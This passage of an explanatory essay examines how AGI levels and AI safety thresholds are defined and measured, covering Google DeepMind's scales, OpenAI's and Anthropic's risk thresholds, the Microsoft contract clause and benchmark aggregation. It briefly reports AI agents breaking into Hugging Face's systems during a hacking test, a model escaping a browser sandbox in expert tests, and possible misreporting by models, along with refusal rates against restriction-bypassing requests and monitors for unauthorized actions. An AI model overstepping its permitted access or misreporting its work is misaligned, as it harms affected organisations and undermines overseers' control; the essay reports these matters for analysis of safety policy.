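The last two rows show two readings of "100% of humans" at Level 5. If the comparison group is a thousand people, the step from Level 4 to Level 5 is the smallest on the scale. If it is everybody alive, that step is about three times the size of any other. The figure of 195 shouldn't be taken literally, since real scores rarely follow a normal curve that far out, but the best score still depends on how many people take part, while the 90th percentile hardly does.

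Level 5 also differs in kind from the levels below it, because it depends on a single person, the best in the world. A tester can estimate the 50th and 90th percentiles from a decent sample, and replacing any one person in the sample would barely change them. But if someone new outperforms a Level 5 system, the system drops to Level 4 even though it hasn't changed.

It is also unclear how decisively a system must win to reach Level 5. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, and AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. Morris and colleagues nevertheless list both as Virtuoso, the level below Superhuman. This is reasonable if Level 5 requires winning reliably, since both programs lost games in those matches, but the cut-off includes no reliability requirement.

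Level 5 is the top of the scale and covers every system that outperforms all humans, no matter by how much. A chess program that always narrowly beats the champion and one that could win even after giving up a rook are both at Level 5. The range is even wider for general systems, because Morris and colleagues think a superintelligence might have skills that people lack, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals. Percentiles can't rank systems on these tasks, because a system that does them badly and one that does them superbly both outperform 100% of humans.

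"Levels of AGI" notes that progress between levels may be nonlinear and suggests that a system able to learn new skills might reach the next level especially quickly. On this scale, even steady improvement would produce uneven gaps between the dates of successive levels.

### Measuring distance from the average person

Google DeepMind has since published two papers that would make parts of the scale measurable. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, are mainly interested in the uneven profile of AI systems, which they call jaggedness. To compare a model's results on different tasks, they express each result as a distance from the human average, measured in human standard deviations:

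*z* = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

They work this out for two of Google's models on two tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition for strong school students, marked out of 15, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles.

| Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (*z* = 1.99) | 14.25 (*z* = 2.29) |
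| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% (*z* = −1.02) | 75% (*z* = 0.47) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was about two standard deviations above strong human competitors in mathematics and about one below ordinary people at the puzzles. The newer model improved at both, but much more at the puzzles. The standard deviation of a model's *z*-scores measures this unevenness, and it was 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for the newer model. The paper uses these figures to illustrate the method, not to endorse the two tests, and two tasks are too few to describe a model.

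*z*-scores measure distance better than percentiles, because a gain of one standard deviation on a test is the same number of points wherever it occurs. But Morris, Altman and colleagues suggest capping *z* at about 3, close to the 99.9th percentile on a normal curve, so that a few enormous scores don't swamp the rest. A system four standard deviations above the average would then get the same score as one forty above it. The cap is sensible for studying unevenness, but it hides the differences that matter most at Level 5.

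The tests also limit how high a system can score. A perfect 15 on AIME 2025 gives a *z* of only 2.5, and a perfect score on ARC-AGI-1 gives about 1.6, which on a normal curve is around the 94th percentile. No system could show that it was at Level 4 on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, let alone Level 5, because even a perfect score is too low.

### The 2026 cognitive framework

The larger project, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), is a plan for the missing test set. It divides human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the basic ones.

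Testers would give a system and a large sample of people the same tasks under the same conditions, with many tasks for each faculty, and then report the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty. The tasks should be private so that developers can't train on the answers. An independent party should audit both the tasks and the results, which would address the complaint that AI companies grade their own systems.

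Burnell and colleagues propose comparing systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, rather than with adults skilled at the task, as in 2023. Testers then don't have to decide who counts as skilled, but the bar for specialist knowledge is lower. Most adults in such a sample remember little chemistry, so a system could outperform nearly all of them on a chemistry test and still score below the average chemist. A "90th percentile" result under the 2026 framework is therefore not evidence of Level 3 on the 2023 scale.

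The rule for breadth has become stricter in one respect, since it replaces "most tasks" with a definite number, all ten faculties. The paper describes a system above the human median in all ten as likely to do well in many real situations, and one below it in any faculty as having a significant weakness. But a faculty score pools many tasks, so a system that can't count the objects in a picture might still score well on perception.

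Their most demanding profile is the 99th percentile in all ten faculties. They considered requiring a system to match the best score in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. They also warn that no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. A random sample of 1,000 adults, for example, has only about a 1% chance of including anyone from the top one in 100,000. The framework could provide decent evidence that a system outperforms almost everybody, but testers would have to seek out the best performers to show that it outperforms everybody.

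Tools also complicate testing. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test a whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose the components and users never use the model on its own. But if a system can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz no longer measures its memory. They leave how to handle this to be decided for each test, and ask that the human participants at least get the same tools.

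How well the faculties predict useful work is also uncertain. According to the 2023 paper, psychological tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in a machine, and tests should use tasks that people value. Burnell and colleagues accept that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance, and they recommend also testing systems on the actual job. Their paper profiles three hypothetical systems but no real ones.

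When the paper came out, more than two years after the levels, half of the faculties still lacked adequate tests. The accompanying announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), invited outside researchers to build tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Google DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes and gave researchers a month to submit their tests.

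### Shane Legg's three stages

Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who co-wrote both the 2023 levels paper and the cognitive framework, uses a simpler scale for forecasts. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he distinguishes minimal AGI, full AGI and artificial superintelligence. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including rare achievements such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony, and superintelligence goes beyond that range.

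These stages don't correspond exactly to the 2023 levels. Most adults can write a letter of complaint but not a will, so a system that wrote good letters and bad wills could be minimal AGI. It would not be Competent at drafting wills, because the 2023 levels compare a system with people who know how to do the task. Full AGI is probably near the top of Level 4, since very few people produce new theories or good symphonies.

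Legg gives minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years after it, which would mean between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI arrived in 2028. In 2023, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* listed "why he expects AGI around 2028" among its topics, without the word "minimal". In September 2026 he was still comfortable with the forecast and thought it premature to say that AGI had been achieved, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. The same article gives Google DeepMind's definition of AGI as a system with the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. That sounds closer to full AGI than to minimal AGI, so Legg's forecast for a system meeting the company's definition would be several years later than 2028.

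He has also proposed a test. The system must pass a comprehensive set of typical human tasks, and then teams of people with access to every detail of it must search for months without finding a weak point. This is more demanding than passing "most" tasks, although, as with the "living" benchmark, the result depends on how hard people look for failures. A developer might finish a qualifying system in October 2028 and not have the result until the following spring, so a bet on Legg's date needs to specify whether it refers to finishing the system or passing the test.

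## Levels that trigger safeguards or contract terms

A safety threshold is a capability that obliges a developer, under its own policy, to add safeguards or stop. Reaching a new stage on OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's scale doesn't require anyone to act. Contracts can also tie terms to a capability level. For several years, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

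A level that triggers safeguards or contract terms needs four parts: a named capability, a test for it, someone who decides whether a system has it, and a consequence. Building sites use a similar rule for wind. The site manager reads a gauge and stops the cranes if the wind is strong enough to swing a load out of control. The manager also has a deadline to meet, so it matters that other people can read the gauge too.

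### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy sets two thresholds in each of three fields.

| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in making known weapons | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
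| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Does AI research better than any human scientist, or makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

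OpenAI tests models mainly with automated evaluations and sets indicative pass marks for them in advance. It can add slower checks, such as having experts try to get dangerous help from the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, weighs the results and recommends what to do. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

A model that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The 2025 policy did not specify the safeguards for Critical models, but it committed OpenAI to halt further development until it had done so.

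OpenAI rates each field separately, so it doesn't have to combine chemistry and hacking into one level. The first version of its policy, from 2023, also had "low" and "medium" levels. OpenAI later removed them, saying they played no part in its practical work, although the 2023 policy allowed a model to be deployed only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or below. The 2025 policy instead requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves more to the advisory group's judgment.

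### How GPT-6 Astra became Critical

In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached Critical in cybersecurity. This was a preliminary assessment and not yet a classification, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI put some of the threshold's consequences into effect before classifying Astra, by pausing any work on it that didn't meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access.

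OpenAI announced the decision on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Since those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the Chrome component that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on it than OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, Astra also broke out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

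These results are impressive, but deciding whether they meet the definition takes some judgment. The definition requires attacks on "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI doesn't say how many. The expert tests it described involved one browser and one operating system. OpenAI's summary of the threshold also referred to attacks "without a person guiding each step", which is looser than "without human intervention". A stricter reader could have asked for more evidence before calling Astra Critical. OpenAI may have had more, and it seems sensible to err on the side of caution in doubtful cases.

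OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It paused some training for two weeks and held back a large training run until 28 August. The threshold was one reason for these pauses. Another was a security breach in July, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI tightened security for all its most capable models. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said researchers could not proceed with their work until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took.

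OpenAI released Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organizations, and within days to paying ChatGPT users and developers. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. Other people defending computer systems were to get access later. OpenAI had also trained the model to refuse more. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to get around its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining requests, about one in twelve, are left to other safeguards, such as automatic monitors that can stop a task midway. OpenAI warned that these would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

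The "Critical" rating therefore delayed the model's release by some weeks and restricted it, but did not prevent it. In November, OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialized model, and released it to selected security teams, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*.

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) covered another claim OpenAI made about the same model. Nothing in the Preparedness Framework depends on whether a model is AGI, so OpenAI could announce the AGI era without adding any safeguards. The Critical rating, by contrast, had a definition, published evidence and visible drawbacks.

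### GPT-6.2 Astra and AI self-improvement

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. It rated Astra High in AI self-improvement and Sol below High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). None of the GPT-5.6 models had reached High in that field in July, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

| Model | Cybersecurity | Biological and chemical | AI self-improvement |
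|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (November 2026) | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Critical | High | High |

The system card for the new models, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the AI blogger thezvi, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model at this threshold that OpenAI has deployed *externally*. This wording leaves open whether an unreleased model reached the threshold earlier.

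OpenAI used five tests, in which models had to find out why real OpenAI experiments had failed, write faster versions of small programs for an OpenAI chip, cut the time needed to train a small language model, improve a model that was already trained, and compete on machine-learning problems. On what appears to be the third test, GPT-6.2 Astra cut training time by about 43% and Sol by about 15%, according to *2027*, a post on the personal blog therandomarchivist.

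The definition concerns how much a model helps every researcher at the company, and none of the tests measures that. A model could be excellent at speeding up a small training run and still be a poor assistant, for example because it misreports what it has done. Under the framework, automated tests are therefore proxies, and people who can also consider other evidence make the final judgment. OpenAI's internal poll comparing its newest model with a mid-career engineer is closer to the definition than any of the five tests, despite its small sample.

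Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, High in self-improvement triggers only security controls, whereas High in cybersecurity also triggers safeguards against misuse, according to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI regards the self-improvement threshold mainly as an early warning, a point by which it should have made progress on the larger investments that Critical will require. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it went somewhat further and expanded its monitoring for unauthorized actions by the model.

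The Critical threshold for self-improvement has drawn more criticism. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online post, calls it too permissive and impossible to measure, because OpenAI hasn't defined a "generational" improvement or how many months "several" is. OpenAI's only example is making the progress from its o1 model to its o3 model in four weeks, which implies that it originally took about twenty. People could disagree about whether a model that is much better at mathematics but no better at writing is a generation ahead. The post proposes that developers halt when an independent body finds that models can succeed half the time at tasks that would take a person two months.

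OpenAI has said that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. That is probably true, but the threshold could be met without it, because the second half of the definition concerns the speed of progress. A company could reach five times its 2024 speed while people still make some of the decisions.

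### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before other leading companies had anything similar. The policy introduced numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which originally ranked both how dangerous a model was and how well Anthropic had to protect it. Since a revision in October 2024, the numbers have referred to sets of safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determine which set a model needs. ASL-3 is therefore a level of protection and isn't comparable to Level 3 on OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's scale.

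Two of the capability thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. The difference matters because a novice might need a model to explain a known procedure, while a well-equipped laboratory would already know it and gain only from a model that could contribute something new. Anthropic's policy of March 2025 also had a threshold for helping a "moderately-resourced state program" develop such weapons, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*.

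Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, after its evaluators found that the model might help novices build biological weapons. It acted before it was sure, as OpenAI did a year later. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said only that the company's modelling suggested such help "might be possible".

The other main threshold concerns AI research and development. In 2025 Anthropic had two versions of this threshold. A model would reach the first if it could fully automate the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, and the second if it would dramatically accelerate AI progress. According to the post criticizing OpenAI's threshold, Anthropic's figure for acceleration was twice the earlier pace, compared with OpenAI's five times.

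In November 2026 people disagreed over whether Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated from the company's internal data that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her own reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against the policy.

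The estimate of 1.9 is too uncertain to show whether the speed of progress has reached the threshold of 2, because the interval includes values well below and well above 2. The answer also depends on whether the threshold refers to all acceleration or only to the part that AI causes. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of it. If AI caused two thirds of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the speed to about 1.6, which is below the threshold. METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, and progress on vaguer work may have been slower.

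Outsiders can't resolve this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish explained that the evidence was commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up. Those concerns are real, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment more than METR said it was comfortable with. METR also saw a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

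The same pace, 1.9 times the old speed, would fall far short of OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires five times the old speed. Two companies with identical data can therefore reach different conclusions about whether AI research has accelerated dramatically.

The consequences of crossing a threshold are also less clear at Anthropic. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, requires regular risk reports, a published roadmap of safety work, and approval from senior executives and the board for big advances in capability. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes it as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time and little in it is likely to bind the company. If this critic's reading is right, declaring that the threshold had been crossed would oblige Anthropic to explain itself more than to stop.

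### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

Under the original agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before AGI. OpenAI stated publicly that its board would determine when the company had reached AGI. Its charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a poor test for a contract, because lawyers could argue for years about what "most" and "economically valuable" mean, and because OpenAI would both decide whether the test was met and benefit if it was.

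In December 2024 The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had also agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum its earliest investors were entitled to. Profits are easier to measure than general intelligence, but they also depend on prices, competitors and the cost of electricity. A company with a monopoly on a decent office assistant might earn $100 billion without having anything most people would call AGI. The test would also miss a superintelligence if the company that built it gave it away.

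OpenAI and Microsoft announced a new agreement on 28 October 2025. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Reaching AGI would also have less effect on the contract than before, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any models developed after AGI. OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at that point or in 2030, whichever came first.

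The panel removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but the announcement did not define AGI. If OpenAI had presented a system that outperformed most accountants and programmers but could not be trusted to manage a small warehouse for a week, the experts would first have had to agree on what counted as AGI, and a lot of money would have depended on their answer.

### The decision-maker's interest in the answer

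Definitions tend to be more precise when they have consequences. OpenAI's 2024 scale describes Level 4 in one line, while the company's Critical threshold for hacking specifies the kind of flaw, the kind of target and the absence of human help. Both the people who have to halt a training run and the people whose run it is want to know exactly when it must stop.

When reaching a capability level triggers safeguards or contract terms, whoever decides whether it has been reached has a reason to prefer one answer. Under the original contract, OpenAI stood to gain by declaring AGI and Microsoft stood to lose, so Microsoft had the motive and the legal resources to contest a premature declaration. A company that declares a safety threshold crossed faces delays and lost sales, but there is no equivalent opponent to contest its decision, because the people a dangerous model might harm mostly have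 no say.

Companies can also have an incentive to announce a high rating. A rating of "Critical" shows customers and investors that the model is extraordinarily capable, and OpenAI sells access to those capabilities to approved defenders. This may explain part of its willingness to announce the rating, although a company interested only in publicity would be unlikely to have held back its largest training run. Self-improvement ratings are harder to turn into a product, and a finding of Critical there could stop development altogether, so companies are likely to be under the most pressure in that field to find that a model falls just short. According to the post on OpenAI's red line, self-improvement was also the only one of the three fields in which no outside evaluator had tested GPT-5.5.

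A decision-maker who dislikes the result of an assessment can also change the rules. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, saying that it didn't fit the criteria for severe harm and that other policies would cover it. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and reported that OpenAI's own o3 model, when used to evaluate the argument, produced a recommendation to restore persuasion at least as a research category. Anthropic promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protection, it had published capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning signs it had promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the company had published descriptions of its major changes.

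OpenAI's policy allows it to relax the requirements attached to a threshold if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

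### Why developers act early and revise their policies

Developers have good reason to add safeguards before they have proof that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better tools or prompts for it. Missing a threshold also has a much higher expected cost than adding unnecessary safeguards. Suppose unnecessary safeguards would cost a company $1 billion, and a missed threshold would carry a 10% chance of $200 billion in damage. The expected cost of missing it is $20 billion, so the safeguards are worth adding if the chance that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds 5%. On these figures, "cannot rule out" is a reasonable trigger, although a company that counts only its own losses would wait longer.

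There are also good reasons to revise a policy. The 2023 documents were based on guesses about how models would develop and which tests would work. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) attributes the changes to lessons from its own testing and from outside experts, and to the faster pace of releases, which calls for tests that can be run more often. In 2025 OpenAI also said that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, it was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, when Astra may already have reached that threshold. A company that rewrites a rule at that point may well be improving it, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it is doing that or making the rule more convenient for itself.

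One remedy is to let someone outside the company decide. Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that voluntary policies like these may need to become widely mandated standards, possibly involving outside auditors, governments or international bodies. An auditor would still need definitions that two careful people could apply with the same result, and the dispute over Anthropic's acceleration threshold suggests that some current definitions aren't clear enough for that.

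Until then, a forecast that OpenAI will declare a model Critical in self-improvement by the end of 2028 is partly a forecast of the company's decisions. OpenAI might declare it early as a precaution, declare it late because a halt would be expensive, or replace the threshold in 2027. Two people betting on the capability itself would do better to write the 2025 definition into the bet, agree on what counts as a generation, and choose their own judge.

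## Combining many abilities into one level

A general capability level combines many test results into one rank, unlike OpenAI's safety ratings, which are separate for hacking and biology. Anyone who assigns a general level has to decide how far strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another.

Some pairs of systems can be ranked without weighing one task against another. If *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the scores of systems A and B on task *i*, then A ranks at least as high as B when *a*ᵢ ≥ *b*ᵢ for every *i*, and above B when it also scores higher on at least one task. This gives a *partial order*. Its rankings are consistent (if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C), but it leaves some pairs unranked. If A is better at chemistry and B is better at law, neither ranks above the other.

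Tests with more tasks leave more pairs of systems unranked. If two systems' results are unrelated, the chance that one of them wins all ten tasks in a test is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in 500. Real systems that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so one system wins every task more often than that. But once two systems have each won a task, adding tasks can't give either one a win on all of them. To rank such a pair, somebody has to choose a *combination rule*, which turns the separate results into one level.

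### Two systems and five tasks

Suppose system A scores at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on four tasks and at the 40th on a fifth, while system B scores at the 90th on all five. The table uses Google DeepMind's cut-offs, which are the 50th percentile for Competent, the 90th for Expert and the 99th for Virtuoso.

| Combination rule | System A | System B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest result | 40th percentile, below Competent | 90th percentile, Expert | B |
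| Most tasks | Virtuoso | Expert | A |
| Average percentile | 87.2 | 90 | B |
| Average distance from the human mean, in standard deviations | 1.81 | 1.28 | A |

A ranks two levels below B if the tester goes by the weakest result, but one level above B if the tester goes by most tasks.

The two averages disagree because they use different units. A leads by 9 percentiles on each of four tasks, 36 in all, and trails by 50 on the fifth, so B has the higher average percentile. But on a bell curve, the step from the 90th to the 99th percentile is about one standard deviation. A's four leads add up to 4.2 standard deviations, against a deficit of 1.5 on the fifth task, so A has the higher average in standard deviations. A rule for averaging abilities therefore has to specify the unit.

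The best rule depends on what the system is for. If the five tasks are separate jobs, the owner can give four of them to A and hire a person for the fifth, so "most tasks" is a reasonable guide. If they are five steps in preparing a tax return and A is weak at adding up the figures, the weakest result matters more, because a wrong total makes the whole return wrong.

Aguirre applies a demanding version of the weakest-result rule to AGI. He defines full AGI as the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the top human level. A system that needed constant supervision would not qualify, however intelligent and versatile it was.

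### Arrow's theorem and benchmark rankings

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about voting that also bears on benchmarks, if we treat each task or metric as a voter and each AI model as a candidate. We might want a method of combining votes to satisfy these conditions:

- It works for any set of individual rankings and always produces a consistent overall ranking.
- If every voter puts A above B, the overall ranking does too.
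- No single voter dictates the result.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the voters rank those two, and not on where they put C.

Arrow proved that no method can satisfy all of them when there are at least two voters and three candidates.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the resulting problems in HELM MMLU, a benchmark of questions in 57 subjects. On the formal logic questions, three metrics ranked three models as follows.

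| Place | Accuracy | Speed | Shortness of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| 2 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. A majority vote across the metrics therefore produces a cycle, with none of the three models ranked first. The researchers found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

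Averaging each model's places avoids circles, but adding a new model can then reverse the order of two others that haven't changed. In world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 among 15 models. When the researchers added a sixteenth, Llama 2, which was less accurate than all the others but fairly fast, GPT-3.5 moved above Claude 3 Opus. Similar additions reversed the order of existing models in 44 of the 57 subjects.

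These numbers probably overstate the difficulty for capability levels. Larger models are usually more accurate but slower, so rankings by accuracy and speed tend to conflict, whereas a model that is good at algebra is usually good at geometry too. Gordienko and colleagues also show that the circles disappear when the rankings have enough structure. For example, it is sufficient that the models can be lined up in a single order, such as from small to large, so that each metric has one best point on the line and ranks models lower the further they are from it. This held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they tried, or about 41%.

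Arrow's theorem applies to methods that use only ranks. It doesn't apply to an average of scores, which also uses the size of the gaps, as long as gaps on different tasks are comparable. Nor does it apply to levels with fixed human cut-offs. A system's level then depends on its own results and those of people, so adding Llama 2 to the list can't change another system's level. Designers still have to choose whether to base the level on most tasks or on the weakest result, which the theorem doesn't settle.

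They could also publish the partial order and leave some pairs unranked. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024), which concerns algorithms that search for the best solution to a problem, observes that benchmark designers usually aim for one complete ranking despite Arrow's result. A complete ranking is appealing because customers want to know which product is best, and a partial order may not identify one.

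### Ten abilities and one percentage

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to put a number on general ability. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. The theory has three layers, with a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that the standard list has sixteen broad abilities and that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch.

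They ended up with ten domains, each worth 10% of the total.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
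| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in every row, so it ranks higher in the partial order and under any sensible combination rule. The size of its lead, however, depends on how the researchers divided and weighted the abilities.

The standard list treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, but Hendrycks and colleagues split it in two, which doubles its weight. If they had kept it as one domain among nine, GPT-5 would have scored 61%. The weights within domains are also debatable. Planning is worth 1% of the total, the same as quickly moving a mouse pointer. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings could be reasonable, and say they chose equal weights to prioritize breadth.

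Taking the list of domains from an existing theory prevents a developer from passing by picking those where its system does well, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of competing definitions of AGI. The paper adds that although the theory predates the argument about AI, the tests and weights were chosen after that argument began. It also finds the definition unclear on whether a system that performs only when prompted qualifies.

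GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage. The tests include, for instance, recalling a grocery list from an earlier conversation. A developer can make this possible by pasting old conversations into the model's input or by letting the model search its own notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and don't count them as memory, because they become expensive and unreliable once a task depends on weeks of accumulated context. Someone who only needs simple recall, such as the grocery list, could reasonably count them. Giving them full credit would raise the total score by up to ten points.

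No domain can contribute more than 10% to the total, so superhuman mathematics can't make up for poor memory beyond that limit. A total of 100% requires full marks in every domain, but below that the average can be far above the weakest result. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, which fits poorly with a score that adds the domains together. They concede that a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for every domain along with the total.

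### The same scores under stricter rules

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculated the totals with a family of averages that runs from lenient to strict. For *n* domain scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the formula is

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

The formula gives the ordinary average when *p* = 1. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. The result approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the lowest score as *p* goes to minus infinity. Fourati used a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the current figure.

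| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1, ordinary average | 27 | 58 |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
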